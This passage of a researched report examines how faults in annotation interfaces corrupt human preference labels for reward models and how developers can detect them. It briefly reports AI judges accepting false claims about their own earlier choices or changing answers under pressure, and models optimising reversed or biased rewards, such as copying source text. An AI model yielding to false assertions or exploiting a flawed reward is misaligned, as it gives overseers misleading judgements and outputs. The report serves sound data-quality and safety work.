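| Pairs of similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model was least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three patterns did more harm than uniform flips at the same rate in HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but less in Walker. Standard deviations between runs were about 70 to 230, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The effect was clearest in HalfCheetah, where flipping the pairs that the reward model was least sure about reduced the score to 182 at a flip rate of 30% and to 2 at 40%. Uniform flips at 40% left a score of 309.

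Flipping the least certain pairs may be so damaging because the reward model keeps changing. Early in training, it is unsure even about easy comparisons, so the flips can prevent it from learning them. A fixed interface fault would not follow the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues also used a training method that tries to detect and correct wrong labels, so their results partly reflect how well that method recognised each pattern. A reward model trained without it could respond differently.

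The researchers also replaced the program with AI judges that compared images. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, a judge with 7 billion parameters was wrong in 45.8% of comparisons, but the agent still learned the task reasonably well and scored −201. An agent trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237. Most of the judge's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

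The result was reversed with a larger judge that had an error rate of only 7%. The agent scored −158 with the judge's labels and −22 with random errors at the same rate. The researchers ran the larger judges only once each, so this reversal could be due to chance. In either case, the error rate alone would not have predicted the result well.

### Changed ratings

HelpSteer2 has graded ratings, so it can be used to test errors that change the strength of a preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses seven levels, from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response is better and 0 is a tie. It changed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training ratings in one of two ways, then trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B to predict the rating levels.

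The first method, "systematic shift noise", moves a rating one level up or down with equal probability, without going past the ends of the scale. A 1 becomes a 0 or a 2, and a 3 stays at 3 or becomes a 2. This can create or remove a tie, but it never reverses a preference.

The second method replaces the rating with one of the seven levels, chosen at random. For any given preference, three of the seven levels indicate the opposite preference, so replacing half of the ratings reverses about 21% of the preferences. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each share of ratings replaced.

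| Ratings changed | RewardBench accuracy after shifts | RewardBench accuracy after random replacement | Preferences reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Shifting every rating did not visibly reduce accuracy, while replacing every rating with a random one reduced it almost to the level of guessing. The model did slightly worse with 75% of ratings shifted than with all of them shifted, which suggests that differences of three or four points can arise by chance. Randomly replacing 25% of the ratings therefore had no clear effect either.

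Despite its name, the shift goes in a random direction for each rating, so the shifts largely cancel out. This makes it different from a systematic interface fault, such as an off-by-one error in the software, which would move every rating the same way.

According to the paper, the model is robust because it learns the boundaries between rating levels. This explanation would not extend to the off-by-one error, because the tested model's boundaries must be symmetrical around zero. The model can adjust if annotators exaggerate all preferences, but not if the software moves all ratings toward one side.

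### Reversed rewards and complete training runs

A reward model trained with 50% of its labels flipped at random provides no useful training signal, while a fully reversed reward trains a model towards the wrong behaviour. In Best-of-N selection, the reward model trained on 50% flips did no worse than picking a response at random, whereas one with perfectly reversed scores would pick the worst response every time.

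In 2019, a sign error in OpenAI's training code reversed the reward during a training run. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write exactly that. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the output remained fluent and that nobody noticed the problem until the run had finished. The error was not in the annotation interface, but an interface fault that reversed every stored label could have a similar effect, because the reward model would learn to give the worst responses the highest scores.

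The same paper describes a less dramatic case, in which the labelers themselves favoured the wrong behaviour, copying. OpenAI trained a model to summarize texts using 60,000 human comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news.

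The paper offers two explanations for the copying. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. Labelers could also work faster if they mainly checked whether the summary matched the source. OpenAI collected the labels while the model was training, which made quality control harder, and often discovered drops in label quality only after training had ended. The labeling interface did not necessarily cause the problem, but a consistent tendency in human judgements lasted through a full training run and became the model's main strategy.

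Controlled experiments rarely train a reward model on wrong labels and then use it for full reinforcement learning on a language model. Wu used only Best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. Duan and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning on language models, but with a reward model that had not been trained on their flipped labels. Li and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning with wrong labels, but on simulated robots.

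No published experiment appears to reproduce a realistic interface fault in human preference data and measure its effect on a trained language model. A researcher could run such an experiment with existing datasets by reversing the labels for one task type, or by recreating a faulty shuffle that favours one slot, and then training on the result. For comparison, a second model would be trained on data with the same number of labels flipped at random. If the arithmetic for concentrated errors is right, the two models could have similar average accuracy but behave very differently on the affected task.

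## Why ordinary quality checks miss the fault

Developers usually check preference data by testing a reward model on held-out pairs, measuring how often annotators agree, and removing annotators whose answers stand out. All three checks compare labels with other labels from the same project. A fault that affects the whole project changes both sides of the comparison, so the result can look normal.

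No developer appears to have published how these checks performed on human preference data with a known interface fault. The evidence below comes from arithmetic, an experiment with paid workers, tests on AI judges, simulated label flips, and coding errors in political science and medicine.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers typically set aside a random part of the dataset for testing, so the test labels come through the same interface as the training labels. If the interface reverses every label, the reward model reaches the same pairwise accuracy as one trained and tested on correct labels.

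Suppose annotators preferred A to B, and a reward model trained on correct labels gives them the scores r(A) and r(B). Now reverse the label, so that B is the listed winner, and multiply both scores by −1. The loss on this pair is:

−log σ(−r(B) − (−r(A))) = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Reversing a pair and negating the reward function leaves the loss on that pair unchanged. The negative of any reward function therefore fits a fully reversed file exactly as well as the function itself fits the correct file. If training on the correct file leads to 67% accuracy, so does training on the reversed one, with the same average reward margin.

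The training curves also look alike for correct and reversed labels. A reward model's last layer turns the network's internal values into one score, and changing the sign of that layer's weights changes the sign of every score. If those weights start out random and are equally likely to be positive or negative, the model can learn the reversed preferences as easily as the correct ones. A developer who continues training an existing reward model is more likely to notice the fault, because the model's scores will at first contradict most of the new labels. DPO has no such layer, so the symmetry is only approximate, although the loss starts at log 2 with either set of labels.

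Partial reversals do lower the accuracy. Wu's label-flipping experiments kept the original labels on the test pairs, but a real fault would usually affect those labels too. The table shows the estimated accuracy a developer would have measured with Wu's smaller model, DeBERTa, if random flips had affected the training and test labels at the same rate.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on test labels with the same fault |
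|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 66% | 63% |
| 20% | 65% | 59% |
| 30% | 63% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 33% | 67% |

The visible accuracy falls as the labels become more random and recovers as the reversal becomes more complete. With 90% of the labels reversed, it would be back at 63%. Even the drop at low flip rates is hard to use as a warning, because a developer who sees 63% doesn't know that correct labels would have given 67%. Achievable accuracy depends on how often people agree about the responses, which varies between datasets.

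A benchmark with labels from another source would expose a complete reversal, since a reward model that should score 80% would score 20%. It is less likely to expose a fault in one task type. If that task type makes up a twelfth of the benchmark and the model ranks its responses in reverse, the average falls only from 80% to 75%, and a developer could easily attribute the drop to differences between the benchmark and the training data.

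### Agreement between annotators

Reversing everyone's answers leaves agreement unchanged, because two annotators who both chose A now both appear to have chosen B. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is also unchanged.

Agreement can even look normal when the labels contain no information about quality. Suppose each annotator prefers the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree on 68% of pairs. Suppose also that the software shuffles the two responses once per pair, shows every annotator the same order, and loses the record of that order before saving the winner. This reverses both annotators' labels on half the pairs. They still agree 68% of the time, but the recorded winner is the better response only half the time. If the software had shuffled the responses separately for each annotator, agreement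 would have dropped to 50%, which might have prompted an investigation.

A preselected answer can raise agreement between annotators. If two responses are equally good, two independent annotators should agree half the time. If the left response is preselected and 40% of the annotators who prefer the right one leave it that way, the left response gets 70% of the labels and agreement rises to 58%. A developer could mistake the increase for a sign of clearer instructions.

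In the bug-fix labelling project described earlier, correcting the labels at risk hardly changed agreement.

### Removing annotators who stand out

Projects often remove annotators who disagree with the rest. This works if a minority of annotators are careless, but it can remove the correct labels if most annotators use a faulty version of the interface.

Suppose eight of ten annotators receive an update that reverses every answer, while two still have the old version open in their browsers. As before, each annotator prefers the better response 80% of the time.

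| | Before the filter | After removing annotators below 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty-version annotator's average agreement with the others | 60% | 68% |
| A working-version annotator's average agreement with the others | 36% | Removed |
| Average agreement in the project | 55% | 68% |
| Labels that favour the better response | 32% | 20% |

The filter removes the only two annotators whose answers the software stored correctly. Agreement improves, so the developer has reason to think the filter worked. If the update had reached only two annotators, the same filter would have removed the reversed labels, but the developer would probably have blamed the annotators for carelessness and left the software as it was.

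Gold items, which are test questions with known answers mixed into the annotators' work, may not reveal the fault if staff create the answer key on the same faulty screen. If the screen records choices in reverse, the key and the annotators' answers are both reversed and still match, while annotators with a working version fail the test. Checks on speed or attention don't help either, because annotators can work carefully and at a normal pace on a broken interface.

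### Whether annotators notice a wrong choice

Annotators could in principle catch a recording fault if the software showed them what it had stored. Wu ran a relevant experiment, though it was designed to study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose.

Wu recruited 50 workers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of responses taken from a pool of 300 in the HH-RLHF test set. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and the worker had to explain the choice. On four of the 20 comparisons, the page showed the response the worker had rejected.

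Workers pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never did. AI models sorted the explanations by the response each one described.

| What the explanation contained | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the response the page showed | 42 | 21% |
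| General praise that could fit either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a worker chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show a worker defending the rejected response. Workers who described the response they had originally chosen may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap and assumed they had misclicked, or decided that a complaint wasn't worth the time. Wu argues that these differences don't matter for training, because a wrong label stays in the data if the worker notices it but doesn't report it.

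Many of the workers may also have had no strong preference. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is close to chance.

Wu lists several limits. The explanation page showed only one response, but professional annotation tools often show both, which should make a swap easier to spot. Ordinary preference projects collect only a click, whereas writing an explanation could make workers either more attentive or more willing to go along with the page. The sample was small, and professional annotators may behave differently. Two AI models judged whether each worker had detected the swap, and they agreed in every case. Wu considers this a simple task because it means looking for an explicit objection, but recommends that people validate some of the harder judgements about which response an explanation described. The paper also reports a manual check of those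 judgements.

The experiment changed what workers saw after choosing but left the original click intact, so it measures how often people would catch an error if the software displayed the wrong choice. Most of the interfaces described earlier do not show annotators the stored choice, so annotators would have even less chance of noticing that it was wrong.

A detection rate of 9% could still reveal a fault that affects a whole project. Eleven of the 50 workers objected at least once, and one wrote that the responses might be "mixed up". Another nine never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. If a developer's annotation tool showed the wrong choice thousands of times, annotators could make hundreds of similar complaints. These would help only if annotators had a way to submit them and somebody compared them, since each one by itself looks like a worker's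 mistake.

AI judges sometimes accept false statements about their own choices. Wu asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between responses, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other response and asked it to explain why. The model's first answer remained in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

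When the first answer contained a choice but no reasoning, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its original choice was still visible. Six models still caught nearly every error. In a separate test, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, and the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A developer who asks an AI judge to confirm its stored labels therefore has to test that particular judge and word the request without suggesting an answer.

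### Statistical tests on trained models

Wu also compared methods for detecting randomly flipped labels. The most sensitive method used five reward models trained on the original labels and five trained on data with flipped labels. Wu measured how differently the two groups ranked the test pairs, then repeatedly shuffled the results between the groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. This method detected every flip rate tested, including 10%, which had barely lowered pairwise accuracy.

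A simpler method, McNemar's test, compares one model from each group. It takes the pairs that only one of the two models ranks correctly and checks whether one model ranks more of them correctly than chance would explain. With 10% of the labels flipped, 64% of comparisons showed a significant difference. At flip rates of 20% and above, all of them did.

The 64% is about what one would expect from the earlier results. After 10% flips, roughly 520 of the 8,552 test pairs had gone from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 31. The actual gap of about 77 is 2.5 times that, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96 but close enough that some comparisons will fall below it.

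These tests find the corruption because they have something correct to compare it with. Wu had the original training labels for the reference models and unflipped labels for the test pairs. A developer whose interface has been faulty from the start has neither, and would also have to pay to train several extra models. Without a reference, a low reward margin is weak evidence of a fault, because its normal size depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

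The tests also can't identify what caused a difference. Two models trained on the same labels can differ because of their random seeds alone, and Wu's comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for McNemar's test on such models. If a developer compared two batches of data instead, new annotators, harder prompts or a software fault could each cause a difference.

### Reversed codes that passed expert review

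Two published studies, neither involving AI preference data, show how long a reversed code can go unnoticed when experts examine the results but not the step that assigned the codes.

In 2012, Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi published a paper on personality and political ideology in the *American Journal of Political Science*. It reported that people who scored higher on "psychoticism", a personality scale associated with tough-mindedness and risk-taking, were more conservative, when they were in fact more liberal. *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* (2016) explains that the researchers had interpreted the political answers in "exactly reversed" order. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks scientific corrections, quotes the erratum at length.

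The data came from American and Australian surveys from the 1980s and 1990s that were combined in the 2000s. When someone extracted the data for this project, the codebook (the list of what each number means) contained an error. The researchers found it only after going back to original copies of the data. The same mistake affected a paper from 2010 and two later ones, so it had been in print for about five years when the first corrections appeared in 2015. By the time Retraction Watch reported on the case, the 2012 paper had 45 citations.

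Steven Ludeke, then a doctoral student, noticed the problem because the results contradicted many other papers he had recently read. He and Stig Rasmussen raised it in a manuscript. The original researchers had less reason to suspect an error because they had expected psychoticism to go with conservative views. Hatemi told Retraction Watch that their main conclusions depended only on the size and source of the relationship, not its direction. Reversing a scale leaves the size of a correlation unchanged, just as reversing every preference leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, so an analysis of size alone could not have revealed the mistake. Ludeke agreed that the main conclusion stood but objected that other researchers had cited some unusually large correlations in the wrong direction.

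The second case is a medical trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2018, of a programme to help patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease manage their condition after a hospital stay. The published results favoured the programme. Ten months later, Aboumatar and Wise (2019), in *Notice of Retraction*, reported that a programmer had reversed the two groups while changing their codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1, the kind of slip described earlier for option codes in preference data. The team had run test programs, but the output didn't label the groups.

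The corrected analysis showed harm. Over six months, patients in the programme averaged 1.4 hospital admissions and emergency visits for their lung disease, compared with 0.7 for patients who received usual care, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The reversal would have been hard to see in the article because random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so swapping their names leaves the description of the patients looking normal. The original result was also the one people would hope for from such a programme.

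These cases can't show how long a typical reversal lasts, because nobody can count undiscovered ones. AI developers are more likely than the researchers in either case to notice a complete reversal, because a model trained on the reversed labels would behave badly. The faulty UltraFeedback scores, which affected far fewer labels, went unnoticed until after Zephyr's release.

### A long-lasting fault on a feedback platform

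Anthropic disclosed a different kind of fault in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The *Risk Report* does not describe the fault as a labelling error, and it is not evidence that any preference labels were wrong.

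A wrong setting on a feedback platform went unnoticed for eleven months at Anthropic, which has a large safety staff. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so the affected traffic never reached the systems that would normally have reviewed it. The company's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

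To assess the damage, Anthropic had an AI model search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It could investigate this one afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts.

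## Finding a fault before, during and after collection

To find an interface fault, a developer has to compare the labels with something that did not come through the same screen and software, such as an answer known in advance, a label from another software version or a judgement collected elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for human preference data with a known interface fault. The evidence below comes from arithmetic, evaluations of language systems, simulated label flips and second human judgements of existing preference pairs.

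### Sending known answers through the live screen

A developer can test the whole path from the screen to the training file before any annotator starts work. The developer loads pairs in which one response contains a marker, such as "pick this one". A person or a script then clicks the marked response in every pair on the live screen and submits the answers. After the usual export, the developer checks that every marked response is in the "chosen" field of the file that the training program will read.

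The marked response should appear in every slot, and the test should cover every task type, answer option and browser that annotators will use. If the task asks for the more harmful reply, the marked text belongs in the "rejected" field. For a rating scale, the tester submits each point on the scale and compares individual rows rather than totals, because reversing the scale can leave the totals unchanged. A short training run on the test file should then raise the scores of the chosen texts. If it lowers them, someone has swapped two column names or reversed a sign after the export.

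A single test pair exposes a fault that reverses every label. Losing track of the shuffled order reverses about half the labels, so a test with ten pairs would miss that fault about once in 1,000 attempts. If a fault affects one pair in ten at random, the tester needs 44 pairs for a 99% chance of seeing it. The developer should repeat the test after every change, because an update can break the software. The test doesn't show how the layout affects people's judgement.

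Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, recommend a partial version of this test, which they call a dummy experiment. A program generates answers in place of participants and runs the rest of the analysis on them. Their example compares texts from three systems and needs 3,240 ratings. In one dummy run, the systems always received 2, 3 and 4 points, and agreement between the simulated participants was perfect, as it should be. In another, the ratings were random and agreement was close to the level expected by chance. If a script confused two systems, their fixed scores would be swapped. But the program doesn't enter its answers on the screen, so a dummy experiment misses errors that occur between the click and the saved answer.

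Thomson and Belz also suggest testing that every item has the right number of judgements, which would catch answers that overwrite one another. Thomson and colleagues, who found flaws in all six experiments they examined, recommend testing that the outputs being compared are different. This would catch a text paired with itself, but not a wrong text that differs from its partner.

They also cite a software engineering estimate of one or two defects per 100 lines of code that has not had rigorous quality control. At that rate, a 500-line export script would contain five to ten defects. They ask for a second researcher to review every piece of code, or to write another version and compare the results.

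Thomson and colleagues prefer menus of valid options to boxes for typing scores. A menu can still record a valid answer that the annotator didn't intend, so it should start with nothing selected. Thomson and colleagues also recommend running a pilot before every experiment and checking its results both by hand and automatically. In a pilot for preference data, staff could sit beside a few annotators, write down which response each one says is better, and compare their notes with the exported data. Asking annotators to confirm their stored choices would work less well, since Wu's workers pointed out only 9% of the swaps.

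### What the software should record

Randomly assigning responses to slots prevents some of the harm from position bias and makes faults easier to find. If the order is random, response quality cannot explain why the left slot wins more often. The software should randomize the order separately for each annotator and save an identifier for the response in each slot at each click, so that nobody has to reconstruct the order later.

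A useful log also records the text as displayed, how much of it was visible, the controls' starting positions, the time, and the software version. A developer can then recompute every label from the logged clicks and compare the results with the training file. A mismatch reveals a recording fault, even if the fault affects the whole project. The log won't reveal a display fault by itself, but the developer can use it to compare annotators who saw different things.

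Those comparisons are clearest when the developer gives an update to a randomly chosen half of the annotators first. If everyone switches on the same day, a change in the labels could come from the update or from prompts and models introduced at the same time.

### Gold items

Gold items can measure the error rate of each software version if staff write the answer key outside the annotation screen and identify the right answer by its text. Suppose annotators on a sound version get 95% of gold items right. A version that reverses every label records the wrong answer for 95% of them, and staff can see the fault after three items. A version that flips 10% of labels at random changes 9.5% of the answers from right to wrong and 0.5% from wrong to right, so the error rate rises from 5% to only 14%.

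| | Version that reverses every label | Version that flips 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers stored as wrong | 95% | 14% |
| Gold items needed | 3 | 220 |
| Wrong answers that count as a warning | 2 or more | 20 or more |
| Chance of a warning from a sound version | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a warning from the faulty version | 99.3% | 98.9% |

If one item in 20 is a gold item, the developer would detect the reversal after about 60 items and the 10% flips after about 4,400. To detect the 10% flips separately in each of ten task types, the developer would need 2,200 gold items for each version. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the gold items should go to many annotators, or one careless person could set off the warning.

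The correct answers to gold items should be on the left half the time. In the earlier example, the left option is preselected and 40% of the annotators who prefer the right-hand response leave it that way. Annotators would then appear to answer 97% of gold items correctly when the correct answer is on the left and 57% when it is on the right. If staff had put every correct answer on the left, the developer would see 97% and conclude that the annotators were doing unusually well.

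Gold items are less useful for finding position bias, which matters most on close pairs, because staff choose items with an obvious answer.

### Repeated pairs in reverse order

To measure position bias on close pairs, a project can show some pairs twice, swapping the two responses' slots the second time. Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators choose the first slot 55% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, annotators will choose the first slot both times for about 30% of such pairs and the second slot both times for about 20%. Without position bias, the two figures would be the same. If the same annotator judges a pair twice, the showings should be far apart, because people may remember their first answer.

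Reversed repeats also reveal a fault that ordinary agreement rates do not. In an earlier example, the software showed all annotators a pair in the same shuffled order and lost the record of that order, yet annotators still agreed 68% of the time. If the second annotator sees the opposite order and the software still treats the first box as the same response, the recorded agreement falls to 32%. A fault that reverses every label does not lower agreement in this way, because two labels that matched still match when both are reversed.

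### Slot shares and other simple statistics

After collection, the easiest audit is to count how often the response in each slot won. Feedback Forensics, a free program for analysing preference data, reports the share of pairs in which the first response won. Its input file needs one column for each response and one for the preferred text. The response columns have to follow the original slot order. If an export always puts the chosen response first, the share is 100%, and if someone shuffled the columns afterwards, it is about 50% regardless of how often each slot won on screen.

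When responses are assigned to slots at random, an audit can check whether annotators choose one slot more than half the time. Using the rough test of two standard errors, it takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55% share from 50%, and about 10,000 to distinguish a 51% share. The audit can't detect a reversal of every label, because that turns a 52% share into 48%, which looks like a slight preference for the other slot.

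The program also reports how often the longer response won. If that share drops after an update, one possible cause is a text box that now cuts off the end of long responses.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a further audit that measures which traits annotators favour. For each pair, an AI judge picks the response that shows more of a trait, such as verbosity. A program compares these picks with the annotators' choices and calculates a "strength" between −1 and 1. A positive value means annotators tend to choose the response with more of the trait. The program shuffles the responses before the AI judge sees them and sets chance agreement at 50%, so the annotators' position bias can't produce apparent agreement.

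In MultiPref, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels. For every trait, the two sets from the same kind of annotator differed by at most 0.02. Each set had about 10,000 labels, so a software version with that much data should have a similarly stable profile. Reversing every label would change a strength of 0.30 to −0.30, and reversing a random 10% would reduce it to 0.24.

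If the whole project uses the faulty version, the developer has no normal profile to compare with. A verbosity strength of −0.30 would be unusual compared with other datasets, but annotators following an instruction to favour short answers could also produce it. Findeis and colleagues warn that the values depend on the prompts and responses in the data, and that they show correlations, which may not reflect why annotators chose as they did.

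### Agreement by version, date and task

To compare versions of the interface, a developer can have annotators judge some of the same pairs under different versions. If two people on the same version agree on 68% of pairs, as in the earlier example, and one version reverses every answer, agreement across the two versions drops to 32%. The drop indicates a fault in one version but not which one, which the developer can determine with gold items.

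If one version of the interface flips 10% of labels, agreement across versions falls only from 68% to 64.4%. Detecting that drop takes about 700 shared pairs, even if the developer already knows that 68% is normal. If every version has the same fault, agreement is the same everywhere, so breaking it down by version doesn't reveal the fault.

Developers can break down agreement, slot shares and gold results by date and task in the same way. But dividing the data into 200 groups and testing each at the usual 5% threshold produces about ten warnings even when nothing is wrong. A developer who finds an odd group should check it again with new labels before blaming the software.

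### Changes in the annotators

Annotators themselves can also cause a sudden change in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test whether stress or distressing material shifts what annotators prefer. They would look for drift within a work session and over months, and for sudden shifts around changes to the instructions, the models or the company that employs the annotators. Finding that the labels stay stable after accounting for prompt topic, model version and changes in instructions would weaken their hypothesis.

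The same analysis could help distinguish annotator strain from software faults. A fault introduced by an update should begin at the update and affect everyone who received it, whereas strain should build up with exposure. The two can still coincide if, for example, an update brings a new queue of distressing prompts. Datasets often include timestamps, but annotator identifiers are less reliable and records of earlier assignments are often missing.

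Because outsiders rarely have those records, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe a test of finished models. It uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 asking for neutral information, and 50 where a model might either refuse or offer support. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The researchers measure features such as how early the model affirms the user's feelings and how soon it moves to advice.

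They make five predictions. Annotators should increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure grows. In affected models, the resulting style should be strongest on prompts about distress, and models trained with different groups of annotators should differ most on those prompts. Affected models should also validate more than they redirect, and refuse less often in borderline cases. Testing the first prediction requires companies' private data about individual annotators.

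The framework is a proposal without results. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model to see whether the measurements work, but it could not show that stress caused any difference. The test of finished models avoids relying on held-out labels from the same annotators, but an unusual style could also come from the company's design choices, the other training data or the instructions given to the model.

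### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding label errors, which the program Cleanlab implements. The method takes the stored labels and a model's predicted probabilities for examples the model did not train on. It estimates how many examples have each combination of stored and true label, assuming that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

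Suppose the left response is clearly better in 500 pairs and the right response is clearly better in another 500, but a preselected left option causes 200 pairs in the second group to be labeled left. The file then has 700 left labels and 300 right ones. A classifier that learns the label frequencies in each group exactly will predict a left label with 100% probability when the left response is better, and a right label with 60% probability when the right response is better.

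Confident learning calculates a threshold for each label, which is the average probability that the model gives to that label among the examples that have it. Here the thresholds are 83% for "left" and 60% for "right". The 200 wrong records are labeled "left", but the model gives them a 40% probability of "left" and a 60% probability of "right". Only the probability of "right" reaches its threshold, so the method counts them as "left" labels that should be "right". It finds no "right" labels that should be "left", which suggests that the preselected option caused the errors.

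This result depends on knowing the original slots, which a file of chosen and rejected responses doesn't record. Assigning the responses to random sides would spread the errors evenly between them and hide the clue.

Confident learning fails if the model has learned the fault. In the earlier example where a fault reversed all coding labels, the better response wins 20% of the recorded comparisons in coding and 80% elsewhere. If the model learns these frequencies, confident learning flags 20% of the labels in both groups. The flagged coding labels are the ones that name the better response, while those flagged elsewhere are unusual answers that the software stored correctly. If all the flagged labels were removed, every remaining coding label would name the worse response.

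### Committees of reward models

A developer can check the data with reward models trained on other data, which will not have learned the fault. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored both responses in each HH-RLHF pair with eight reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. They counted how many of the eight gave the chosen response the higher score. The last column of the table shows what eight independent coin flips would produce.

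| Models that agree with the label | Harm data | Helpfulness data | All pairs | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| 1–3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% | 35.9% |
| 4–7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% | 63.3% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% | 0.4% |

More than 25% of pairs had low or no agreement with the committee of reward models, but this figure doesn't measure how many labels were flipped. On the harm data, the share was 39%, slightly more than chance would give. When people judged a sample of the pairs again, they often said that both responses in a harm pair were bad, an answer the reward models couldn't give.

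A committee can detect a fault that affects the whole dataset. If someone had reversed every label in HH-RLHF, the share of pairs with no agreement would have been 37% and the share with full agreement 7%. If only one twelfth of the labels were reversed and those pairs were otherwise typical, the overall share with no agreement would rise from 7.1% to 9.6%, which is easy to overlook. Within the affected part, it would still be 37%, so the developer should calculate this share separately for each task and version.

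The normal level of disagreement also varies by task. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model's scores often conflicted with the ratings in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer but conflicted less with a set of code comparisons, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to see. Comparing two versions of the interface on the same task removes this source of variation.

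The committee members can also share a fault. Yeh and colleagues mention UltraFeedback as typical training data for such models. If several members had been trained on its faulty scores, their votes would not be independent.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways to clean preference data. One uses a committee of six outside reward models. Another trains eight reward models on the suspect data itself and flags the pairs with the smallest reward margins. If every label were reversed, this second method would flag the same pairs, because the trained scores would reverse too.

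Yeh and Li removed the pairs that most of the outside committee voted against. On all four datasets they used, models trained on the remaining pairs had higher average scores than models trained on the original data. For HH-RLHF, the average score rose from 6.0 to 7.3. The scores came from another reward model, which may score responses much as the committee does. Yeh and Li could not measure how many flagged labels were wrong or how many wrong labels the committee missed, because nobody knows the correct labels for these datasets.

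### When the model is wrong about the person

A reward model predicts what other people preferred in other projects, so an annotator can disagree with all eight models and still have answered correctly. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a user asks for travel ideas, and one response suggests shopping while the other suggests a zoo. The better answer depends on the person. The experts in MultiPref also favoured verbose responses less than GPT-4 Turbo did, so an audit based on that AI judge would flag some labels only because the experts cared less about length.

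To learn why the committee disagreed with the labels, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 pairs again. They examined the pairs where no reward model agreed with the original label and most of the three people also disagreed with it. They attributed 64% of these cases to mislabelling, 18% to subjective questions or different standards, and 18% to pairs where both responses were harmful, irrelevant or wrong. Even this selection, where errors should be most common, contained many labels that were not clear mistakes. Yeh and Li also inspected 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many vague prompts and plain greetings, as well as some correct labels.

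Even a perfect model of people's preferences could not show whether a particular label was wrong. Suppose people prefer response A 90% of the time and the software flips 10% of labels at random. Of 100 labels, on average nine favour B because the annotator chose B, and another nine favour B because the software flipped a choice of A. Nothing in the text or the label distinguishes the two groups.

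*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives a general limit for data with one annotation per pair. Under its assumptions, methods can recover flipped labels only where the score difference exceeds a level that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, n. This is because, under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators genuinely choose the lower-scoring response about once in n comparisons when the score difference is log n. With 30,000 pairs, log n is about 10.3, which is far larger than the score difference in most pairs.

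Patterns across many labels are more informative than single labels. A real preference for concise code should appear under every software version and in both slots. If annotators were randomly assigned to versions, and the committee contradicts the coding labels from one version but accepts those from another, the annotators' taste is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Influence functions

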